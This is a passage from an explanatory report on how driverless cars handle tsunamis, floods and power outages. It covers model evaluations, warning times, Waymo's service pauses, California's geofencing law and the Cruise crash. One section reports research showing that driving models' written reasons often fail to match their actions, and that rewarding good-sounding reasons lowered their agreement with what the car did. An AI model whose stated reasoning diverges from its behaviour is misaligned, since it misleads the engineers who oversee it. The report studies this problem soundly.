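| Simulated scenes in which the car left the road | 17% ± 3 | 11% ± 2 |
| Simulated scenes with a close encounter | 4% ± 3 | 3% ± 2 |
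| Distance between close encounters that were the car's fault | 0.86 km ± 0.11 | 0.87 km ± 0.18 |

The improvement in staying on the road is encouraging. The evidence on close encounters is weak, because there were only 75 simulated scenes, each 20 seconds long. A fall from 4 to 3 per cent amounts to about one scene, and the margins of error overlap. Other road users in the simulation followed their recorded movements and did not react to the car.

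NVIDIA excluded events that happened more than 4 metres from the recorded path, to avoid faults in the simulated images. This scoring could not properly assess an escape that took the car far from that path. NVIDIA also drove a test car through city streets without human intervention, but does not report the distance or the number of rare events. Its illustrated example is a stop at a red light.

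NVIDIA used larger tests for its newer model, Alpamayo 2 Super. It reports that the model came within 0.911 metres of the human path on 1,434 difficult samples and scored 1.50 in 913 simulated scenes. If NVIDIA still defines this score as it did for Alpamayo-R1, the car drove an average of 1.5 kilometres between incidents in which it left the road or had a close encounter. The earlier model was tested on different scenes, so the figures do not show how much the newer model has improved.

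NVIDIA tested Alpamayo-R1 on clips from regions that were left out of its training data. This checks whether the model's skills carry over to new places, but not whether it can handle a new kind of event, because training clips from one region may contain the same kinds of event as test clips from another. The earlier experiments with language models have a similar weakness, since the models' training text may have included reports of the Tesla incidents that inspired the tests.

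A more direct experiment would remove one kind of event, such as flooding, from the driving data and then test the car on it. Researchers could repeat this with fires, landslides and so on. The result would still come from a finite list. If a car handled all of 20 withheld kinds, and these were a random sample of the kinds it might meet, the 95 per cent upper limit on the share it would mishandle is the solution of

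(1 − *p*)²⁰ = 0.05,

which is about 14 per cent. The sample would not really be random either, because researchers can withhold only the kinds of event they have thought of. Even so, success on withheld kinds would be much better evidence of general reasoning than success in another town.

### Whether the written reason controls the car

A car might write "retreat from the water" in its reasoning and then stay where it is. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) tested how closely four driving models' actions depended on their written reasons.

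They first changed the reason but not the camera images, for instance by replacing "nudge left" with "nudge right". To account for the effect of wording, they compared the result with that of a paraphrase. In Alpamayo-1.5, an updated version of NVIDIA's model, changing the decision moved the path 14 to 19 per cent as much as blanking out the cameras did. Two other models, AutoVLA and ORION, generally responded more to removing the text or replacing it with meaningless filler than to changing its meaning.

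They also compared the models' original reasons with their paths. AutoVLA ended up on the side it had stated in 187 of 202 scenes, while Alpamayo-1.5 did so in 71 of 155, slightly worse than chance. This test may understate the agreement, since a car that nudges left on a right-hand bend can still end up further to the right. But the median end points of Alpamayo-1.5's "left" and "right" paths were 1 centimetre apart, compared with about 7 metres for AutoVLA.

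The model's structure helps to explain how this can happen. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) describes how Alpamayo's action expert uses both the written reason and the vision-language model's internal record of the images and the car's past movement. The action expert can therefore plan a path from the images with little influence from the written reason.

NVIDIA had already found a related problem in Alpamayo-R1. When it rewarded the model only for giving good reasons, their average grade rose from 3.1 to 4.5 out of 5, but the proportion that matched the car's actions fell from 62 to 53 per cent. Adding a reward for agreement raised the proportion to 85 per cent. That is a reasonable answer to the objection, but NVIDIA used the same kind of rule to measure agreement as it had used to reward it. Alpamayo-1.5 was also trained with reinforcement learning, and still did badly on Manalu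 and colleagues' left-right test.

A weak link between a car's written reasoning and its actions is not always dangerous. When the reasoning is wrong, passengers are safer if the car relies on its cameras and avoids the lorry ahead. But with a weak link, engineers cannot treat a sensible explanation as proof that the car will act sensibly, so they would have to test its movements separately.

### Fitting the reasoning into the time available

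On a powerful NVIDIA processor, Alpamayo-R1 took 99 milliseconds to turn images into a written reason and a path, compared with 29 milliseconds for a path alone. The wave would move about half a metre in the extra 70 milliseconds, so the delay would hardly matter.

The model achieved this speed by writing only about 40 tokens, roughly a sentence. At the same rate, 1,000 tokens of reasoning would take 1.75 seconds, during which the wave would advance 14 metres. A car 100 metres from the wave would have time for this, but a car 20 metres away might not. Generating the path also adds delay, and *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (2026) identifies it as the bottleneck that remains after changes to the reasoning stage.

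Larger models may have more of the general knowledge that the argument depends on, but they are harder to run in a car. Alpamayo 2 Super has 34 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network, compared with about 10 billion in Alpamayo 1. NVIDIA's main answer is distillation, in which a large model helps to train a smaller one. IT-Online's *Nvidia’s Alpamayo family accelerates reasoning-based autonomous vehicle development* (2026) reports that the company intended its models to help train others rather than run directly in vehicles. NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026) also presents large models as a foundation for models that can run within the limits of a car's computer.

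Distillation, which trains a small model to copy a larger one's responses, may make the model fast enough for driving but lose the knowledge needed to handle a tsunami. A small model trained on ordinary driving clips might copy the larger model's responses to them well without learning how to respond to a wave. Developers would have to test the small model on rare events, because the larger model's scores do not show what the small one has retained.

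### Cummings's claim about context

Missy Cummings disputes that these systems have the kind of knowledge a human driver has. In IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, she argues that neither language models nor the AI in driverless cars can "understand" a situation, its context or factors that are out of sight. One of her examples is a Cruise robotaxi that hit the back of an articulated bus in March 2023. Its software had estimated where the bus ended from the dimensions of a normal bus and rejected lidar data that showed the true position. Software would fail in the same way if it rejected an accurate measurement of a wave because the measurement did not fit its predictions.

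In Verdict's *Nvidia rolls out 32bn-parameter Alpamayo 2 Super for robotaxis*, NVIDIA chief executive Jensen Huang says the company's tools will let developers build systems that "understand edge cases".

Recent results contradict Cummings if she means that such models cannot use context at all. Elhafsi and colleagues' language model could distinguish a working stop sign from a picture of one on a billboard. When Manalu and colleagues edited objects out of the camera images, the driving models' explanations no longer included them. But the new path did not always match the new explanation, which supports a narrower version of her claim, that a model can describe a scene correctly without driving accordingly. Huang's claim needs evidence about what the cars do, and NVIDIA's published tests do not yet show that the cars can handle a kind of event missing from their training.

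## The case for keeping cars off the road when danger is forecast

A driverless car that is already on high ground when a tsunami arrives does not need to recognise or outrun the wave. Templeton relied partly on this point in *How would a robocar handle an oncoming tsunami?* He expected cars to receive tsunami warnings through the same data stream as traffic and weather reports. They could then use terrain maps to identify low areas and route around them. He argued that a driverless car would therefore rarely face the wave, because it "simply would not have been going down that road".

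This approach could work even for hazards that the designers overlooked, as Hollander overlooked tsunamis. A company could have its cars leave any area under an official emergency warning, whether the cause was a tsunami, a failing dam or a chemical leak. The company would still have to work out which direction was safe for each hazard, since high ground doesn't protect against a wildfire.

A reader of Templeton's post expected governments to take charge by sending cars electronic notices of exclusion zones. Driverless cars with passengers would have to leave the zone, while empty ones would go in to collect people who needed to evacuate. The reader also noted that a government could abuse this power, such as by stopping cars from reaching a protest. Templeton replied that he hoped it would not happen. He said cars should obey their owners, and any law on exclusion zones should apply to people,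 who could then choose whether to obey it.

### How long a tsunami warning leaves

Seismometers detect an earthquake within seconds, and scientists at a warning centre estimate its position and size within minutes. If a large earthquake has struck under or near the sea, they issue a first warning before anyone has measured a wave. Japan's weather agency bases its first forecast on tsunamis it has already simulated. Pressure sensors on the seabed and tide gauges on the coast later show whether there is a tsunami and how big it is, and the centre then extends, reduces or cancels the warning.

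A tsunami in water of depth *h* travels at about

*v* = √(*gh*),

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. In an ocean 4,000 metres deep, that is about 200 metres per second, or 710 km/h. A wave from Kamchatka, in the Russian Far East, has to cross about 6,000 km of ocean to reach San Francisco, which takes more than eight hours. A wave that starts 100 km offshore, in water with an average depth of 1,000 metres, arrives in about 17 minutes.

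The time available for moving cars is what remains after the centre has issued its warning. The table gives approximate times for four earthquakes.

| Earthquake and place | First official alert after the earthquake | Dangerous waves arrived or were due | Time left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hokkaido 1993, island of Okushiri | 5 minutes | Within 5 minutes | None |
| Tohoku 2011, coast of Iwate | 3 minutes | 30 to 40 minutes | About half an hour |
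| Northern California 2024, Fort Bragg | 5 minutes | 26 minutes | 21 minutes |
| Northern California 2024, San Francisco | 5 minutes | 86 minutes | 81 minutes |
| Kamchatka 2025, San Francisco | Under an hour | More than 8 hours | More than 7 hours |

Templeton wrote that tsunamis no longer happen by surprise, and the coast at Yamada had been under an official warning for about half an hour when the water came. People were still driving there. A driverless fleet could do better if it acted on the warning at once, without waiting, as people do, to see how the neighbours respond.

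The first warning can also be wrong. In 2011 the Japanese agency at first underestimated the earthquake and forecast a tsunami of 3 metres for Iwate. It later raised the forecast to 6 metres and then to more than 10. Cars that retreated only from land below 3 metres could have stopped in the path of the water. After the largest earthquakes, the agency now first warns of a "huge" tsunami without giving a height.

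After the magnitude 8.8 Kamchatka earthquake of July 2025, the Japan Meteorological Agency issued a tsunami advisory for Japan's Pacific coast and raised it to a warning about an hour later. The highest wave recorded in Japan, 1.3 metres, came more than three hours after the first waves. Operators of driverless cars therefore need to be able to enlarge an exclusion zone quickly and keep it in force after the first wave has passed.

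The northern California tsunami warning of 5 December 2024 overestimated the danger. A magnitude 7.0 earthquake struck off Cape Mendocino at 10:44 a.m., and the warning covered the coast as far south as the San Francisco Bay Area. The fault had slipped mainly sideways, which lifts little water, and no damaging tsunami came. The centre cancelled the warning after about an hour.

Operators can tolerate many false alarms if withdrawing the cars is cheap. Let *C* be the total cost of clearing the roads, including the harm to people who needed a ride, and *L* the loss that clearing them would prevent if the danger is real. Clearing the roads is worthwhile when the probability of real danger, *p*, satisfies

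*p* > *C*/*L*.

If taking cars off the road costs $1 million and would prevent a loss of $20 million, it is worth doing whenever the danger is more than 5 per cent likely. For a tsunami that could kill hundreds of passengers, the threshold would be much lower.

### Waymo's weather pauses

Waymo now withdraws its cars for some forecast storms. On 25 December 2025 it paused service in the San Francisco Bay Area because of what it called the "critical severity" of a flash flood warning, according to KTVU's *Waymo pauses San Francisco service amid severe weather*. The notice in its app cited the National Weather Service. Service resumed later that day, according to a Waymo spokesperson cited in Guessing Headlights' *Another Week, Another Pause*.

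In May 2026 Waymo halted its service in Austin, Dallas and Houston, according to Transport Topics' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*. San Mateo Daily Journal's *Waymo pauses driverless car service in Atlanta and Texas* (2026) reports that Waymo described the Texas pause as a precaution against forecast severe weather. In San Antonio, however, the company had stopped after floodwater swept an empty car into a creek on 20 April. It had promised to re-examine how its vehicles respond to severe weather alerts before restarting there, according to Texas Public Radio's *Waymo set to return to San Antonio after flood incidents paused service* (2026). In Atlanta, too, Waymo paused service after a car had become stuck, and it blamed the speed of the storm.

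Waymo's two pauses in November 2026 show how much timing matters. On the 18th, the company had monitored a storm for hours, reduced the number of cars on the road and stayed in touch with emergency managers, according to Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026). It stopped the service at about 11 a.m., but by then videos showed cars blocking flooded streets, as Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) describes. Mayor Daniel Lurie said at least five had become stranded. Downtown San Francisco had 2.31 inches of rain that day, nearly as much as it normally gets in all of November.

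Five days later, Waymo paused service before the weather arrived. City officials had been talking to the company for several days about further storms, according to Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms*. Waymo announced the pause on a Sunday and stopped service at 4 a.m. on Monday the 23rd. It cited forecasts of atmospheric rivers (long bands of very moist air), king tides (the highest tides of the year) and public safety advisories, according to ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026).

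| Start of pause | Signal | Cars already stuck in that storm? | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 December 2025, Bay Area | Official flash flood warning | None reported in the accounts above | Less than a day |
| May 2026, Austin, Dallas and Houston | Forecast of severe weather | Not in these cities, according to the same reports | Each city to resume when its weather allowed |
| 18 November 2026, Bay Area | Rain and flooding under way | At least five | Until the next day |
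| 23 November 2026, Bay Area | Forecasts, tides and advisories | No, the pause came first | No end date given; gradual return planned |

Waymo itself decided on each pause. City officials discussed the last one with the company beforehand, but Lurie said afterwards only that "we appreciate their decision". A less cautious company might have kept its cars on the road under the same forecast.

Jeffrey Tumlin, a former head of San Francisco's transport agency, has suggested a middle course, in which regulators should ask how many driverless cars are reasonable on city streets at a given time, in a given place and in given weather (Small, 2025, *Waymo Shut Down San Francisco Robotaxis on Christmas*). The storm of 18 November shows the limits of this idea. Waymo had already reduced its fleet, which left fewer cars exposed but did not make the remaining cars better at avoiding deep water.

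Pausing early also inconveniences riders. Lurie asked residents to avoid unnecessary travel that week but suggested that they use Monday for errands and holiday journeys. Waymo's cars were already off the road by then. The company said it wanted to keep routes clear for emergency crews, which is a good reason during a flood, but riders lost a day of service when the mayor thought they could still travel.

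### California's emergency geofencing rules

California has created something close to the exclusion zones that Templeton's reader predicted. Assembly Bill 1777, passed in 2024, added section 38751 to the state's vehicle code. The section, published on FindLaw, took effect on 1 July 2026. It allows an emergency response official to send a manufacturer an emergency geofencing message directing driverless cars to leave or avoid a place. The official can identify the place by street address, intersection, coordinates or any other customary method.

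Dispatchers, police officers, first responders such as firefighters, and other emergency response officials can use this power. The official who uses it must give an initial duration based on a reasonable assessment of the emergency, and may extend it if necessary.

The manufacturer then has two minutes to "issue direction to its fleet to leave or avoid the area identified". The deadline is for sending the instruction, so a car 3 kilometres inside the zone may lawfully still be there ten minutes later. The California DMV described the rule more strictly in its announcement of 28 April 2026, saying that any car inside the zone must exit, no more may enter, and violations may lead to a company's permit being restricted or suspended.

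The motor-vehicle department's regulations repeat the two-minute deadline. California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* defines an "avoidance area" as one that the manufacturer must direct its cars to leave or avoid. An earlier draft differed from the statute, and San Francisco, in comments published by its transport agency, SFMTA, asked the department to return to the statute's wording, which makes officials responsible for setting a message's duration and extending it where needed. The city noted that some emergencies restrict a road for days, while in others traffic can return before every crew has left. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* records that the department accepted commenters' objections and brought the definition into line with the law.

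California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, which contains the rules for passenger service, also requires a company to staff an emergency telephone line and answer calls within 30 seconds. Its remote staff must be able to immobilise a car, let an official move it, or make it move as the official directs. These powers help if one car is blocking a fire engine, whereas the geofencing message is meant for the whole fleet.

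The law suits a tsunami better than a forecast storm. It defines an emergency as "a sudden, unexpected occurrence demanding immediate action". A tsunami warning after an earthquake plainly fits that definition, while king tides do not, because astronomers can calculate them years ahead. A storm that forecasters have discussed for several days fits less well than a tsunami, and an official might have to wait until streets began to flood before using the power with confidence. The department can separately restrict a company's operations by weather, area, hours or fleet size, but it does so to correct problems with that company's service. The operator therefore usually decides whether to stop before a storm.

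Officials also have to prepare before they can use the system. Once an official gives notice that they want to send such messages, the manufacturer has 30 business days to supply the necessary information. A coastal county that first made contact on the day of an earthquake could wait six weeks for instructions for reaching the fleet.

### Hazards that arrive before the warning

The time in the tsunami table has to cover several steps. Suppose local officials take 10 minutes to define a zone and send the message, the company uses its full two minutes, and a car is 3 kilometres from the edge of the zone. At 20 km/h, the car needs another 9 minutes to get out. The total is 21 minutes, the same time Fort Bragg had in 2024. In San Francisco, the same car would have had an hour to spare, unless evacuation traffic had slowed it to walking pace.

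A company could save most of the first 12 minutes by connecting its fleet directly to the tsunami warning centre and storing the evacuation zones in advance, so that it would not need a separate order for each town. A direct connection would not have helped on Okushiri, where the waves came as quickly as the warning. Coastal authorities there and elsewhere tell people to treat strong or long shaking as the warning and move to higher ground at once. A car could follow the same rule if it could detect the shaking, which is easier when it is parked than when it is driving on a rough street.

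Templeton also expected cars to receive earthquake alerts, as people in Tokyo did on their computers. These alerts work because electronic signals travel much faster than seismic waves. Strong shaking moves through the ground at about 3.5 kilometres per second, so it takes about 29 seconds to reach a city 100 kilometres away. If detection and transmission take 10 seconds, a car there has 19 seconds to slow down and get off a bridge. The alert gives little information about whether a tsunami will follow, but a car on a low coast could start moving inland after the shaking without waiting to find out.

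Even an imperfect warning system could greatly reduce the danger from a rare disaster. In the earlier invented example, a disaster trapped 500 cars once every 50 years. Suppose a usable warning comes before nine disasters in ten, and the company clears 95 per cent of the cars each time. The average number trapped per disaster is then

0.1 × 500 + 0.9 × 0.05 × 500 = 72.5,

or about 1.5 a year. In ordinary driving, that fleet prevented about 1.7 deaths a year. Releasing the cars would therefore save lives on average even if every trapped car had one death.

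This is a strong argument for planning around forecasts. But one disaster in ten would still trap all 500 cars, and their passengers' safety would depend entirely on how the software responded to the water.

### Passengers and people who need to evacuate

An order to leave an area is simple for an empty car to follow, but a passenger may have a child at home inside the zone or be unable to walk from where the car stops. The California statute has no special rule for passengers who are already on a trip. A car approaching the zone must stay out, so its passenger will end up at the boundary or somewhere else.

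The regulations require a way for staff to talk to passengers when conditions endanger them. Staff could explain the danger and agree on a safer destination, unless they had to do this for hundreds of cars at once. On 18 November one passenger's car stopped at a flooded junction, and operators moved it remotely to the right-hand lane only after half an hour of failed attempts, Infobae reports. Pausing service earlier would have spared her the wait, since a company can finish most trips on dry streets before a storm.

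People without cars may need robotaxis most when officials want the streets clear. Templeton's reader would have sent empty cars into the danger area to fetch them, but California's rule keeps cars out. These aims conflict because roads have limited capacity. If 5,000 private cars leave a district by two lanes that each carry 1,800 cars an hour, the evacuation takes about 83 minutes. Adding 500 empty robotaxis to the queue makes it 8 minutes longer. But if each robotaxi carries four people who would otherwise have driven out in pairs, the 500 robotaxis replace 1,000 private cars, and the evacuation takes 75 minutes.

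The calculation assumes that the robotaxis are already in the district when the warning comes and do not get stuck. In comments to the department published by SFMTA, San Francisco warned that a car whose map omits a freeway's shoulders and exit ramps may be unable to use them during an evacuation, and could then obstruct everyone behind it. The city suggested that the department consider a broader requirement on emergency and disaster operations.

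Walking may be better than using a car, whether or not it is driverless. Japan's official road guidance is not to evacuate by car unless there is no other way to escape a tsunami. Under the same guidance, drivers who leave a car on the road should park it on the left, with the key inside and the doors unlocked, so that others can move it. This advice is meant for cars with drivers. A robotaxi could keep the road clear by dropping passengers near a slope or a tall building and then moving out of the way. This would work badly for somebody in a wheelchair, who might need the car to go all the way up the hill.

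An operator could discover many problems by rehearsing for emergencies. Yoshida reports in *Can Computer Drivers Act Like Humans in an Emergency?* that Koopman wants a full-scale rehearsal in San Francisco before the next major earthquake. American airports must already hold a full-scale emergency exercise every three years. Koopman argues that only a trial run can reveal a missed assumption, such as a wrong telephone number. He also points out that if 98 per cent of 1,000 cars respond correctly, the other 20 still cause trouble.

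### Misused orders and failed networks

Templeton's objection to government control is weaker for robotaxis than for private cars. A company usually owns the robotaxi, so the passenger would not control the car even if its owner did. Under California's law, the order also goes to the manufacturer, which then directs its cars. This resembles the law Templeton wanted, one that applies to people who control their own technology, although the two-minute deadline leaves the company little time to question an order.

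A police officer could still abuse this power, for example by declaring an emergency around a lawful demonstration to keep every robotaxi away. The statute limits the power to sudden emergencies and requires a stated duration, but it does not require a judge's approval or a public record of each order. Publishing a log of the orders after each emergency would let courts and journalists check how officials had used the power, and it would not slow an evacuation.

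Someone could also send a false message. The law allows "commonly available communication methods", which may be easier to imitate than a dedicated system. Manufacturers must separately certify that their vehicles meet industry standards for resisting cyber-attacks and false control commands. They could use the set-up period to agree with each official on how to confirm that messages are genuine.

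An earthquake may break the connection that all of this depends on. The power failure that stalled many robotaxis in December 2025 cut electricity to nearly a third of San Francisco, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). An earthquake strong enough to cause a tsunami could knock out mobile phone masts as well as traffic lights when every car needed a new route.

California requires companies to monitor the link to each car through a redundant communications network. They must also describe what the car can do if the link weakens or fails. A company could satisfy this rule with a car that stops when it loses contact, which would be dangerous on a low coast after an earthquake. A safer car would store the tsunami evacuation map, with a standing instruction to head for high ground if the connection fails after strong shaking. It would sometimes make an unnecessary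 trip uphill, but it could escape a tsunami without receiving a warning.

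## Whether stopping is a safe response to the unknown

However a developer prepares it, a driverless car will sometimes meet a scene that its software cannot interpret, so it needs a default response, usually to stop and ask a person. In *How would a robocar handle an oncoming tsunami?* Templeton explained that developers prefer this response because when a car does not understand its situation, doing something is usually much riskier than doing nothing. He thought this was a good strategy for most floods but the wrong one for a tsunami.

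The two cases differ mainly in how much time they allow. Suppose the water in a street rises by 1 centimetre a minute and a car's underside is 15 centimetres above the road. By the earlier watertight-box estimate, the car would float after about 37 minutes, so a person has time to look at the scene and suggest a way out. The wave in the earlier reversing example would arrive in only 12.5 seconds.

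Stopping can also do harm when no disaster is approaching. There is much more evidence about such cases, most of it from San Francisco.

### When a stop counts as a minimal risk condition

A car that cannot continue should reach a minimal risk condition, which is usually a stop. A stationary car will not run into anybody, but it still takes up part of the road. How safe the stop is depends on where the car is, who needs the road and how many other cars have stopped at the same time.

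SAE J3016, the engineering standard that defines levels of driving automation, sets no minimum quality for such a stop. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith writes that he has been pushing for a minimum for four years. At level 4 of the standard, a car must reach safety without human help, while at level 3 a person must be ready to take over. Smith argues that a car belongs at level 3 if it pauses in a live lane to wait for remote staff when a human driver would not pause there.

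Companies tend to describe better stops than that. In early 2026 Senator Edward Markey asked seven developers about their remote staff. Aurora (2026) replied that if a request from one of its driverless lorries went unanswered, the lorry would make a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway. Waymo replied, in the same collection, that its cars can find a place to pull over if they lose contact. But a car that is still connected and waiting for an answer may not have started its fallback, and could wait in the middle of a junction.

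Stopping can also leave passengers in a dangerous place. On 31 March 2026, more than 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped in Wuhan, China. Some stalled on overpasses and elevated roads, trapping passengers for up to two hours, according to Gioino (2026). Caixin Global (2026) reports that a suspected system failure triggered safety stops, that some passengers got out in traffic and that there were minor collisions. Police said nobody was hurt.

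Driverless cars that stop can obstruct firefighters. By August 2023, San Francisco's fire department had logged about 50 written reports of interference by driverless cars that year, according to *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders* (City & County of San Francisco, 2023). Some cars stopped on the route to an emergency, and others blocked the entrance to a fire station.

An ambulance's chance of getting through falls quickly as more cars stop. Suppose it has to cross ten junctions and stopped cars block one junction in 100, at random. The ambulance has about a 90 per cent chance of a clear route. If stopped cars block one junction in ten, that chance falls to 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent.

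### The San Francisco outage of 20 December 2025

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, Fortune reports. Many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers halt and take turns. Waymo says its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

But sometimes a car asked remote assistance staff to confirm that it could go. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution early in its deployment, and says they worked well in smaller outages. This time so many requests came at once that the staff fell behind, and some cars stood at junctions waiting for an answer.

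In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses robotaxi services, Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its cars had operated in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that met the commission's definition of a car unable to proceed without outside help. After more than 96 per cent of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself.

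Waymo cautioned that some of these 1,593 stops had other causes, such as congestion. The figure counts stops, not cars, although SFCTA, the county transportation authority, later wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled. Waymo has not said how many of the stops happened at dark signals, so nobody can calculate from the published numbers how often the cars failed at them.

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) includes an account of the same evening from the city's emergency services. Dispatchers sent out an ambulance at 5:14 p.m., and a disabled Waymo blocked its way. Staff called Waymo's hotline for first responders at 5:28 and again at 5:55. The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. The filing does not include information on how the delay affected the patient.

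At 5:32 p.m. firefighters set out for a burning building near Grant Avenue, and the city told robotaxi companies to avoid the area. The first unit arrived in four minutes, but a Waymo blocked another. A dispatcher who had called the hotline was still on hold 21 minutes after the city's first warning. Mayor Daniel Lurie texted Waymo's co-chief executive about a car blocking a fire engine on Grant Avenue at 5:46 p.m., according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026).

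The two filings agree on the broad course of events and differ on several details.

| | Waymo | SFMTA, for the city |
|---|---|---|
| When trouble began | About 5 p.m., after hours without notable problems | By about 2:20 p.m., when a Waymo blocked firefighters at the burning substation |
| Scale | 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, not all at dark signals | 42 separate reported incidents, against 6 on the previous Saturday |
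| Cars that emergency crews moved | Aware of two | At least four incidents |
| After Waymo suspended service at 5:55 p.m. | Staff hurried to park cars or recall them to depots | Reports peaked between 6 and 8 p.m. |

Dispatchers called the hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on those calls, mostly on hold. One employee stayed on the line for 53 minutes. A stalled car also delayed a public transit vehicle by 41 minutes. The city concedes that its records are incomplete and that the outage caused much of the disruption. Emergency calls rose by about 40 per cent that day, and the large majority of them did not involve driverless cars.

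City officials described these effects at a hearing on 2 March 2026 and said that staff had retrieved cars manually at least 63 times. Waymo apologised. Sam Cooper, who works on its incident response, admitted that "we did not perform well" during the outage, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. But the company declined to say how long its disabled cars had blocked traffic or how many cars it runs for each remote operator, SFCTA reports. Outsiders cannot tell how many of the 1,593 stops mattered without knowing where each one happened and how long it lasted.

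### Remote assistance under load

An example with invented numbers shows how a service that normally answers promptly can fail within minutes. Suppose 50 staff each answer one request a minute on average, and 40 requests arrive each minute. Waits are short. If requests arrive at random and handling times vary in the usual way, fewer than one in ten has to wait.

When 100 requests arrive each minute, the backlog grows by 50 every minute. After ten minutes, 500 requests are in the queue, and a new one has to wait ten minutes.

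A real backlog would level off, because a waiting car does not drive on to the next dark signal and send another request. Suppose the 100 requests a minute come from 800 cars, each of which sends one for every eight minutes of driving. Once 400 cars are waiting, the other 400 send only 50 requests a minute, and the staff can keep up. Each car then waits about eight minutes, and half the fleet is standing still at any moment, even with all the staff working at full speed.

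Waymo told Senator Edward J. Markey that it had about 70 remote agents on duty worldwide for more than 3,000 vehicles, or roughly one for every 43. It said that an average request took "a matter of seconds", but waits could still be very long on one bad evening. Outsiders cannot calculate likely waits for a real fleet because all seven companies refused to disclose how often their vehicles request help, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Markey's office.

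Answers from remote staff may not get the stalled cars moving, either. Smith noticed that some stalled robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have to move particular cars first. He also speculated that a car might reject everything its remote staff recommended. Waymo's cars can reject advice, but the company blamed the delays on the backlog.

Koopman told Fortune that the episode looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software fault. He thought Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars began having trouble. The city's peak in reports after 5:55 p.m. suggests, however, that stopping new trips takes time to help, because the cars are still on the road. Zoox, another robotaxi developer, told Markey that it monitors how busy its remote staff are and reduces the number of available robotaxis when necessary. That precaution works whatever is causing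 the requests, if the company acts before the queue starts to grow.

### What Waymo changed

By the end of January 2026, Waymo had set up an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dead traffic signals. The company could also mark a region as blacked out to give the cars there more context. Chinmay Jain, a director of product management, said at the hearing that cars with this information "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark lights (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*).

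In the hypothetical queue, the regional marker could work better than hiring more staff. If it removed 60 of the 100 requests a minute, 50 staff could easily handle the remaining 40. Without it, the company would need more than 100 people ready for an event that might happen once a year.

William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, had already argued that the cars could have resolved the jams if Waymo had let them drive without the confirmation step. His point has a simple form. Let *p* be the probability that asking prevents a mistake, *H* the harm the mistake would do, *t* the expected wait in minutes and *k* the harm done by each minute of waiting. Asking is worthwhile when

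*pH* > *kt*.

If the wait rises from 10 seconds to 8 minutes, the right-hand side becomes 48 times as large. It grows further as more cars stop, because each extra minute then blocks more people. A rule that made sense for a small fleet with idle staff can be wrong for a large fleet during a blackout, even if the cars and junctions are the same.

Removing the human confirmation check also creates a risk. During the outage, police directed traffic by hand at some junctions, and a car that treats every dark signal as a four-way stop could drive against an officer's instructions. Hogan reports in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that Waymo issued a recall in November 2026 that covered problems at manually controlled intersections. But human confirmation does not prevent all such errors. Federal investigators found that a Waymo had illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after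 a remote assistant gave the car incorrect information.

The change also applies to only one known cause, power outages. In July 2026, Waymos idling in holiday gridlock in San Francisco ran out of battery and blocked traffic for hours, according to Trock (2026), in *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*. Telling the cars about a power outage would not have helped. The incident also shows that a stopped car may lose the ability to move if it waits long enough.

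### The Cruise crash of 2 October 2023

A crash in San Francisco two years before the outage shows why getting out of the way can be worse for a car than staying put.

On 2 October 2023 another vehicle hit a woman and threw her in front of a robotaxi owned by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi ran over her. Fortune (2024) reports that it detected a person and stopped, but that its software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact. With the woman pinned between its wheels, the car then began to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres). She suffered severe injuries. Cruise, summarising a law firm's review, also attributes the dragging to the pullover manoeuvre.

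Pulling out of traffic might have been reasonable after a side impact, which is what the software had inferred. The manoeuvre was dangerous because that inference was wrong, and the car could not reach a safer position until it had identified the collision correctly. If it had stayed where it first stopped, it would have blocked a lane but not dragged the woman.

Other developers face the same problem. Waymo told Markey that its cars pull over when they detect a collision, with or without confirmation from a remote operator. The cars therefore don't have to wait in a queue for an operator, but pulling over is safe only if the car can tell whether somebody is underneath it. A developer could require a car to stay still after any impact until it had ruled that out, but this would block more lanes after minor bumps.

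### What each alternative requires the car to know

To pull over, a car needs a clear path to a free space and must detect whether that space is the entrance to a fire station. On a crowded evening, there may be no suitable space nearby. Waymo has a tool that lets specially trained staff prompt a stopped car to creep onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 miles per hour, but the company said in February 2026 that nobody had yet used it outside training. The tool requires a working connection and an available staff member, so it would be least dependable in a disaster.

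A car that continues slowly needs to understand less of the scene. At 10 km/h, a car that reacts in half a second and brakes at 3 metres per second squared stops within 2.7 metres, so it needs to check only a short stretch of road. This makes creeping attractive at a dark junction, but the car must still recognise other drivers' right of way and any officer directing traffic. It must also determine that the road surface is sound, which is hard to do through murky water.

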